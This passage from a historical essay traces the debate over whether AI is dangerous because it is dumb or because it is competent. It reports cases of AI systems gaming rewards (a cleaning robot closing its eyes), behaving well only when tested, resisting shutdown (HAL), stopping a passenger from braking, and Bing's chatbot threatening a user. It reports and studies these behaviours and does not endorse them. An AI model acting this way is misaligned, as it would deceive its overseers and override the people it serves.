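Suppose a hospital uses a program that misreads 10 per cent of scans. The doctors don't trust it, so they check every scan and catch 95 per cent of its errors, which leaves five scans in a thousand wrong. The hospital then buys a program that misreads only 1 per cent, and after a few good months the doctors stop checking. Ten scans in a thousand are then wrong, twice as many as before. If the doctors had kept checking, the better program would have left far fewer errors. Parnas's point depends on whether people stop checking as programs improve, and he didn't measure that.

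Parnas's evidence was mostly stories from the early days of AI. In 1967 he sat on the committee for a doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them. The program had worked when its author demonstrated it, but Parnas repeatedly made it fail when he tried it himself. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". The story is a good reason not to trust demonstrations, but it is weak evidence of how often programs failed in 2017.

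Parnas also wanted computers to run only programs that engineers could show would behave correctly in any situation that might arise. This standard would exclude most of modern AI, since nobody could show that for a deep learning system at the time. He allowed that AI is harmless where a wrong answer doesn't matter, as with a phone's assistant, so the standard applied mainly to important decisions.

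### A dumb machine with missiles

Bundy conceded that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction. He thought people had nearly done so with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles, and lasers would destroy them before they reached orbit. The system would have only seconds to act, so no human could approve the decision.

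Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the system would most likely raise a false alarm and start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but a person had been there to stop retaliation. He recalls that British defence scientists working on the project admitted to a group from Edinburgh that they agreed. The American government later changed the project into what he calls a saner programme.

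A rough calculation shows why the missing human mattered. Suppose an automatic system checks for missiles once a minute and raises a false alarm once in ten million checks. Over ten years it makes more than five million checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41 per cent. If a person reviews each alarm and catches 99 per cent of the false ones, the chance that one gets through falls to about half a per cent.

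The concession weakens Bundy's claim that dumb machines are no threat to humanity. In his account, humanity is safe because people will refuse to give such machines enough power. He hoped, but did not argue, that weapons developers had learned this, and his own explanation of why people over-trust machines suggests that they might not have. He also mentioned the flash crash of 2010 as a similar problem in finance. Still, the missile case is strong evidence for the most serious version of the incompetence view, because the false alarms had actually happened and the proposed machine could have caused a catastrophe without any goals of its own.

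Bundy discussed mass unemployment separately. He expected automation to arrive as a coalition of narrow systems, with people to coordinate them and handle the cases they couldn't. Each worker would become far more productive. He thought that whether everyone would have a decent job and a living wage would depend more on politics than on technology.

### Bundy's prediction in 2026

Bundy ended by predicting that AI systems would be super-intelligent in a narrow area and "incredibly dumb everywhere else", and that the areas of dumbness would shrink but not disappear. He expected this to remain true even after scientists understood human cognition. People understand how birds fly, he wrote, but they build aeroplanes and helicopters because a more exact copy of a bird would cost too much and isn't needed. Similarly, he expected them to build a "zoo" of machines, each intelligent enough for its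 task, but no general-purpose replacement for humans.

By December 2026 the areas of dumbness had narrowed much further than he seems to have expected. A single language model can write software, translate, prove new theorems and discuss a medical diagnosis. Brooks wrote in 2014 that nobody was really trying to connect a Watson-like understanding of the world to a robot. Several companies now do so. But gaps remain, especially in the physical world. In November 2026 Robohub noted that a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running review of the field, lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot's) among its open grand challenges.

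Bundy was right that areas of dumbness would remain, but largely wrong about the "zoo" of machines that could each do only one thing well. His reassurance depended on that limit, which no longer applies to the leading systems. The prediction that some weaknesses will remain is compatible with almost any progress short of perfection, and a machine with weaknesses can still be dangerous.

His warning about over-trust has held up better. People can easily see that a chess program won't help with a medical question, but a system that answers almost any question fluently gives them fewer clues about where its ability ends. His demand that machines warn people about their limits is therefore probably more important now than when he made it.

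### Did the literal-minded car fail because it was dumb?

Bundy was also answering Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), who took Hawking's fears somewhat more seriously than he did. Eric Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel. *Rise of Concerns About AI* described five classes of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that a system follows too literally, trouble when control passes between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. Bundy wrote that the threats it listed came from AI being too dumb rather than too smart.

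Programming errors fit this description well. Cyberattacks fit it less well, since someone has to carry them out and, according to Dietterich and Horvitz, AI is as vulnerable to them as any other software. For the handover of control, they cite airline accidents in which pilots took over from an autopilot without clearly understanding the situation. A better autopilot might make this worse, because pilots would have less reason to pay attention. The fifth class contradicts Bundy, because Dietterich and Horvitz attribute it to "increasingly competent automation".

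Dietterich and Horvitz call the danger of a machine following instructions too literally the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, after the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. They imagine a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and ask whether it would drive at 125 miles an hour and put pedestrians at risk. They say many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this problem.

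Suppose the airport is 20 miles away. The journey takes 30 minutes at 40 miles an hour and just under 10 minutes at 125. If the car is trying to do what the passenger wants and thinks she wants the faster trip, it has misunderstood her. A more intelligent car would know that she'd rather arrive 20 minutes later than kill someone, so Bundy's reading is correct for a car that is trying to do what she wants.

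But a car that simply minimises travel time could fully understand that she would object and still choose a 10-minute trip over a 30-minute one. More intelligence would help it find faster and perhaps more dangerous routes. It might even predict that she will reach for the brake and find a way to stop her. Bundy's reading doesn't fit this case, because the car is competently pursuing a badly chosen goal. Christiano later drew this distinction between knowing what someone wants and trying to achieve it.

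Dietterich and Horvitz proposed that AI systems should reason about what people intend, ask when they are unsure and always accept feedback. Reasoning about intentions partly requires more ability. But a self-driving car, for example, also has to act on what it learns about its passenger's intentions, and that depends on the goals its designers give it. Dietterich and Horvitz also noted that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

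The same overlap appears in other writing. Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine told to make paper clips, which becomes so capable that it turns everything, including people, into paper clips. In July 2015 a New York Times article, reprinted by TimesLIVE as *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence*, presented a runaway paper-clip machine as an example of stupidity, "something really dumb" on a global scale. Tegmark, one of the most prominent people warning about AI, told the newspaper to fear a computer that is "competent in one very narrow area, to a bad degree", a description either side could have used.

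The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan rejected the fear of superintelligence but, like those who held it, saw a danger in badly designed goals. In *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, Kaplan (2017) wrote that there is no "they" who might take over, and that machines run amok only if people design them badly. In his view, if HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, kills its crewmates to avoid being switched off, its designers failed to prioritise its goals properly. Omohundro and Bostrom would have agreed, but they thought that getting the goals right was extremely hard, whereas Kaplan treated it as an ordinary engineering problem that standards and certification tests could handle.

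Domingos did something similar in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (2018). He argued that machines won't turn on us because they have no will of their own and pursue only the goals we program. He also warned that they are liable to give us "precisely what we asked for instead of what we actually wanted". He relied on people to check the machines' results and verify that they obey their constraints. Yudkowsky had already doubted that people could do this once the results became hard enough to understand.

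### The poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for significant and sustained contributions to AI. The survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

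| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported that 92.5 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article, published that September, had the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

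Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had co-written the Independent article with Hawking, replied that the poll had not asked about a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had then counted this against the view that Russell held. By adding the middle rows to the top one instead, they wrote, Etzioni could have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also noted that Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about harm as well as dates. (The larger surveys of researchers belong to a later part of this history.)

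Dafoe and Russell were right about this. People can think that something is more than 25 years away and also dangerous, as many do about the worst effects of climate change. The question was also too crude to show how confident the fellows were. All 54 in the third row could have ticked "more than 25 years" even if they thought there was a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2041.

The comments that fellows sent with their answers suggest that some of them thought superintelligence was very remote. One wrote "Way, way, way more than 25 years", and added that it would most likely be centuries, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that many would have chosen "several centuries" if he had offered it. He hadn't, so nobody knows how many would have. The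 first ten years ended in March 2026 without a system that met Bostrom's definition, so the zero in the top row was correct.

Etzioni accepted much less of the worry than Russell did, but he didn't reject it. He told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. In his answer to Dafoe and Russell, published with their reply, he apologised for quoting a fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about how urgent the problem was.

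### Why researchers answered as they did

AI researchers worked daily with systems that failed. Etzioni's institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a science test for American eighth-graders, aged about 13. Thousands of teams entered, and none scored above 60 per cent. Anyone who had watched this would find it hard to take the idea of a superintelligent machine seriously. Such experience is excellent evidence about current systems but much weaker evidence about what will exist in 25 years, and programs now pass tests like this easily.

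Researchers also differed in what they were trying to build. *The threats that artificial intelligence researchers actually worry about* (Slate, 2016) explained that people who improve narrow AI don't care how close a system gets to general intelligence, as long as it performs well. So the dangers they saw were mostly effects such as job losses. People who wanted to build general AI had more reason to ask what would happen if they succeeded.

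Researchers made this reply partly out of irritation. Writing about Bundy's article, Motherboard called the previous couple of years "a real cringe-y time to be an AI researcher", with famous people outside the field saying that AI might end the world. An unknown academic who said that AI is hard got less attention than Elon Musk, and a memorable line about Mars or stupid computers was one way to compete for it.

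Researchers feared a backlash too. Kaplan wrote that AI had "a public relations problem", and that talk of machines taking over could delay useful applications and lead to bad policy. A change in what Dietterich and Horvitz wrote during 2015 may reflect a similar concern. They first published their views in January as *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A LessWrong post now headed *(misleading title removed)* quotes them as writing that AI doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". One commenter understood them to mean that the public shouldn't panic, because researchers were working on safety and deserved more money for it. By October they had dropped the sentence about science fiction, and in the new version they urged computer scientists, even those who judged the risk to be very small and far off, to keep investigating the loss of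 control over AI.

Several of these researchers had a financial interest in public confidence in AI. Ng worked for Baidu, Horvitz worked for Microsoft, and Brooks was selling factory robots. That is a reason to check their arguments, but most of what they said about current machines was correct. Financial interest also can't explain the view of Bundy, who had been warning people since the 1980s not to trust dumb machines with missiles, long before anyone worried about Musk's effect on research funding.

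The timing suggests that the researchers had not changed their minds. The AAAI panel was already sceptical about an intelligence explosion in 2009, and the headlines about Hawking and Musk gave sceptics a reason to say so in public and journalists a reason to call them. Researchers also disagreed among themselves. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Korbonits, 2015) reports that Etzioni and Horvitz both signed the January 2015 open letter on AI that Hawking and Musk had signed. The letter asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which people could support whichever danger worried them more. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed established researchers who took the larger danger seriously, including David McAllester, an AAAI fellow who thought that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves.

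Bundy and Kaplan also argued that worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from nearer problems. In May 2017 the science writer Robert Hart replied, in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, that nobody had offered evidence for this. He thought the opposite was more likely and gave one example, which isn't enough to prove it. A new Cambridge centre for the study of AI had opened with $13 million, secured largely through the work of an institute known for studying existential risk.

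The writers who thought stupid machines were the real danger cited few cases of people being harmed. Bundy's medical program was hypothetical, and Parnas's stories were decades old. Hart, who was defending Bostrom, gave a more troubling example than either of them. American courts used software to predict reoffending, and it was twice as likely to wrongly flag a black person as a white person.

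## 2016 to 2022: failures of systems already in use

The court software in Hart's example was COMPAS, made by Northpointe. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared those scores with the defendants' later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

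This left 7,214 people. The first row below follows from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe and other critics pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing regardless of the defendant's race.

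*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that hardly any score could have satisfied both sides. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 60 per cent of the people in each group who are given a 60 per cent chance of reoffending do reoffend. It is balanced if the people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do the people who don't. A score can be both calibrated and balanced only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

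Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each, and that 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second go on to reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who did not reoffend. In the second group it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 per cent of those who did not reoffend.

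A judge has good reason to want a score that means the same for every defendant, while a defendant who was never going to reoffend would rather have the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a wrong label. Kleinberg and colleagues don't choose between these goals, and they point out that the conflict applies equally to risk estimates made by people. As a partial solution, *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes keeping the numerical scores calibrated but adjusting the accompanying recommendations until the error rates match. By the same arithmetic, though, a recommendation would then imply a different chance of reoffending in each group.

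COMPAS scores were a weak predictor of reoffending, but the argument over fairness drew attention away from this. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of the people COMPAS rated as likelier to reoffend did so. Of those it rated as likelier to commit a violent crime, only 20 per cent did. ProPublica's figures don't show how often a score changed a judge's decision.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an important error in the two-year data, which had kept too many reoffenders. This inflated the reoffending rate but hardly affects the second row of the table, which covers only people who did not reoffend. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* disputes some of ProPublica's claims about the secret formula, but suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, which could lead to someone spending extra years in prison.

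Better prediction would solve only some of these failures. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will arrest more of its offenders, and a program that predicts arrests perfectly will rate its residents as riskier. The fault would then be in the choice to predict arrests.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested products that anyone could buy. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two existing test sets, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point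 scale. They ran the audit in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

An average error rate can hide such a gap. In one older test set, released by a US government institute, 59.4 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. With that mix, Microsoft's error rates would average about 2 per cent, and a buyer would have had little reason to look further.

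The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistently good and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else.

Police use face recognition to identify people, a different task from guessing their sex and one that Buolamwini and Gebru left to further research. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many identification programs also produced far more false matches for black and Asian faces than for white ones. The following month, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture from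 a shop's security camera. The case fits both parts of the incompetence view, because the software gave a wrong answer and the police trusted it when they could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did.

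| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's way, and planned to steer round it |
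| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly in the car's way, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it usually treated her as stationary, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. According to the NTSB, the software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Fortune (2019) was therefore nearly right to report that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers".

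The car had enough room to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact it was about 50 metres from Herzberg, travelling at 44.6 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, the hardest braking the software allowed would have stopped it in about 42 metres. Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second delay deliberately, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

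The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had gone from two operators per car to one, rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators looking at their phones, and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The crash fits the incompetence view better than COMPAS does. The software pursued no goal that its makers would have rejected, and a more capable program would very probably have saved the pedestrian's life.

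### From brittle programs to products that don't work

Less than eight months after the crash, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked readers of the New York Times to imagine a self-driving car that fails to notice someone about to cross the street. In the article, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), she called excessive trust the most dangerous thing about AI. She thought programs failed in strange ways because they did not understand what they were processing. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man", and Google Translate, given a sentence about putting a pig in a pen, used the French word for a writing pen. In one study, researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, and vision programs began to misidentify the other objects in it.

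Mitchell also warned about attackers who could cause such mistakes on purpose, for example with stickers that make a car misread a stop sign. This is misuse, but it exploits a weakness in the system, so a less brittle system would reduce the danger.

The psychologist Gary Marcus collected more systematic evidence in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), which lists ten limits of the technique. In one experiment, the average accuracy of sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage of text fell from 75 to 36 per cent when researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the passage. A program that excelled at the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved its paddle to a slightly different height. Marcus concluded that such programs learn patterns that work in a narrow set of circumstances, and that people wrongly credit them with ideas such as "wall" and "tunnel". *The 30-Year Cycle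 In The AI Debate* (2018) compares his list to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of a much earlier generation of AI.

By 2019 Marcus was writing about products. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) told newspaper readers that AI had a "trust problem". Amazon's face recognition service had compared all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and found 28 matches, all of them false. Amazon objected that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended to police. That is a fair objection to the number of matches, but it is not very reassuring, because the lower threshold was the service's default.

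The experiments described real failures but were poor guides to how long those failures would last. In 2018 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer such questions easily. In his March 2022 article in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that making language models larger had not made them reliable or truthful.

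In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues applied the worry about trust to language models. A language model learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Bender and her co-authors argued that it strings words together without reference to meaning, as a parrot might, and that readers supply the meaning because they are used to text written by someone who meant something. Fluency therefore hides mistakes. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The police would probably have asked an Arabic speaker if the translation had been garbled.

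The paper also criticised the energy that large models consume and the text they learn from, much of which over-represents young men from rich countries. It warned that extremists could use a model to fill message boards with recruiting material, which would require the model to write well. The comparison with parrots has turned out to be a poor guide to what language models would be able to do, since later models prove new theorems, but the point about fluent mistakes doesn't depend on that comparison.

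In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and three colleagues argued from such cases that companies, critics and lawmakers tended to assume that AI products work, and so went straight to asking whether they were ethical. One example was a Michigan system that wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. Asking for such a system to make accusations more fairly or explain them better doesn't address the main problem, which is that the accusations are false.

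Raji and her colleagues sorted failures by where they arose. Some products attempt impossible tasks, such as reading someone's criminal tendencies from their face. Others are badly built, fail in real conditions, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Most of the remedies already exist, including product liability, consumer protection and fraud law, and applying them doesn't require a theory of machine intelligence. The paper's cases are failures that somebody had noticed and reported, so they can't be used to estimate what share of AI products fail.

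### Harm from systems that work

Some of the harms that people grouped with these failures came from systems that did what their owners wanted. Buolamwini and Gebru mention that American police could search the faces of at least 117 million people, and that they subjected black people to such searches more often than others. A program that made no errors would not change that. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese authorities were using face recognition to pick out and track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The authorities intended this biased targeting, and greater accuracy made it worse.

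Critics of face recognition often complained both that it picked out the wrong people and that it let the police follow anyone anywhere. It was reasonable to make the two complaints together, because the same people tended to suffer from both problems. But only the first supports the view that the main danger of AI is its incompetence, since better software would reduce mistaken identifications but make the police better at following people.

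Stuart Russell thought that harm from one kind of working system, social-media algorithms, supported the competence view. In October 2019 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an essay from his new book, *Human Compatible*. Russell wrote that the algorithms had learned to get more clicks by manipulating what people want, with disastrous consequences for democracy. He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. As he had warned in 2014, such an objective will leave out things that people care about.

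Social media is a good illustration of how an algorithm could change people's preferences, but Russell gave no measurements to show that this had happened. ProPublica and the Gender Shades audit, by contrast, had counted errors. To support his claim, someone would have to separate the algorithm's effect on people's preferences from what they already wanted to read.

Russell also answered the argument, which Bundy had made too, that nothing can be smarter than humans overall because intelligence has many dimensions. He wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this has done little to protect them from humans. Rodney Brooks thought a machine clever enough to subvert society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that it might understand this and have no reason to care.

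Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, disagreed with Stuart Russell. She quoted his example of a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of the human population. Mitchell thought such a machine was incoherent, because it would be wiser than any human and yet lack common sense. She argued that general intelligence can't be separated from the emotions, values and social judgement that people acquire by growing up in a society, so a machine with general intelligence would also have sensible goals.

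Mitchell conceded that she couldn't prove this. Russell answered that a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. That example is too easy, because a passenger enters the car's destination separately, while a general system might acquire its goals and its knowledge together. But Mitchell's argument needs a machine that cares about what people value as well as knowing it, and more intelligence more obviously supplies the knowledge than the caring. She also wrote that generally intelligent AI would take many decades, if not centuries, to arrive, which now looks far too long.

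### Narrow systems and general ones

In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in a Washington Post article, *The AI we should fear is already here*, that worry about a distant superintelligence distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. Most of his examples were of AI that worked, such as automation that displaces workers and AI used to watch people and manipulate public debate. He agreed with the critics of COMPAS that the danger was already present, and to some extent with Hawking that it came from capable machines.

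The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the argument was like saying that because climate change already contributes to hurricanes, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. A reader objected that future climate change is more of the same, whereas narrow AI doesn't grow into superintelligence. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander answered by distinguishing between a program that learns and what it has learned. A formula for deciding who gets parole will never play chess, and neither will a finished strategy for Go. But the learning program that DeepMind had used for Go became the world's best player of chess within a day, and then of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

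Alexander expected researchers to keep making such programs more general, moving from board games to video games, writing and art, and eventually to whole careers. He has been largely right, and today's language models come from the same broad family of methods as the image programs that Marcus criticised. COMPAS has a weaker link to these models. It is closer to the parole formula, and Alexander granted that nobody fears such a formula becoming superintelligent.

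Because they share a method, the narrow systems of one decade are probably informative about the general systems of the next, but this doesn't show that a general system will pursue a goal nobody intended. Alexander didn't claim that catastrophe was certain. He cited forecasts from the site Metaculus, which gave a 25 per cent chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 23 per cent chance that, if one happened, AI would be involved. Together, these imply about a 6 per cent chance of a catastrophe involving AI.

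Others on his side were less patient. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) included "Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety" in a long list of objections and likened people who dismissed AI risk to people who deny climate change. The comparison was unfair to someone like Acemoglu, who was worried about AI. It also overstated the evidence for AI risk, because scientists had measured the planet's warming for decades but, as Yampolskiy admitted, nobody could yet test a superintelligent system.

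### Attempts to join the two concerns

Some researchers had already tried to treat the two dangers as one technical subject. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, described five ways in which a cleaning robot might go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster.
- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes.
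- It throws away something valuable because its owner can't check every decision.
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean in an office and does something dangerous in a factory.

The first two are problems with the goal, and would get worse if the robot became smarter but its instructions did not improve. The last is brittleness of the kind Marcus documented. Amodei and his colleagues wrote that people could usefully discuss accidents without bringing in extreme scenarios. This made the subject respectable to engineers who would never have read Bostrom. It left open how much a fix for a cleaning robot would help with a machine that could outwit its designers.

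In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge's two centres for the study of AI and existential risk, argued that the division into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. They said research that makes present systems more reliable and easier to understand may help with later ones, and the rules governments adopt early will shape what they can do afterwards. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone added in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several separate questions, including how capable a system is, how soon it does harm, and how severe and certain that harm is. Acemoglu's article illustrates the confusion, because it treated present harm and capable machines together while others treated them separately.

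A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested a simpler compromise, fixing today's problems and learning from them. Alexander agreed up to a point, but he also wanted researchers to build small versions of future problems in the laboratory, because it is safer to "poke and prod" at a toy system than at one that can act against them. The blog mentions an existing example of what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which a program with very little intelligence learned to recognise when it was being tested and behaved well only then.

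### Why the cases came when they did

These cases emerged as the systems came into use. Nobody can count the errors of a risk score in court before courts use it, and in 2010 few companies sold face recognition as a service that a graduate student could test. Which failures became famous also depended on what outsiders could examine. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all offered public demonstrations of their software. Google had no public gender classifier, so the audit did not include it. A death on a public road brought in federal investigators, who could get Uber's data. Private software used by a bank or an employer could have been just as bad without anyone outside knowing.

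ProPublica also released its data, and researchers, including many with no particular interest in courts, used it for years to test definitions of fairness. The field gained a place to publish with the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in 2018, whose proceedings included *Gender Shades*. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* appeared at later meetings. The conference attracted lawyers, social scientists and people from the groups that the faulty systems had treated worst, few of whom had taken part in the debate over superintelligence.

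The evidence had changed, but this doesn't mean that people had changed sides. Marcus had been criticising neural networks since at least 2001, and Mitchell reused a line that Domingos had written before any of these audits. The competence view was also gaining support in the same years. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called Russell's book proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about.

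The critics reached their largest audience through a dispute inside Google. Gebru had moved there to help lead its work on AI ethics, and managers asked her to withdraw the parrots paper or take Google employees' names off it. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while the company described her departure as a resignation. Thousands of people signed a letter supporting her, and newspapers around the world explained language models to readers who had never used one.

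## Late 2022 to 2023: chatbots bring back the fear of capable machines

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, on 30 November 2022. By January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). Most of them could now test claims about AI for the first time, by asking for an essay, a poem or some computer code and judging the result in seconds. The answers were often good, but they also included invented books and events, presented as confidently as everything else.

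Researchers call it a hallucination when a language model presents a false statement as fact. ChatGPT hallucinated because its training had taught it to write likely text, the same skill that impressed people. When someone asks for a court decision, likely text consists of two surnames, a volume number and a date, whether or not the decision exists.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. One user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, that the film had not come out, and that the user had "not been a good user". It urged a technology journalist to leave his wife. When a student who had published its confidential instructions asked what it thought of him, it wrote that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first.

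The chatbot didn't know what year it was and had no means of carrying out a threat, so it seemed unlikely to conquer anyone. It had probably learned its quarrelsome tone from its training text. Still, Microsoft presumably didn't want a product that threatened its customers, and it had released one. The company first responded by limiting conversations to five questions, which made the behaviour rarer but didn't explain it.

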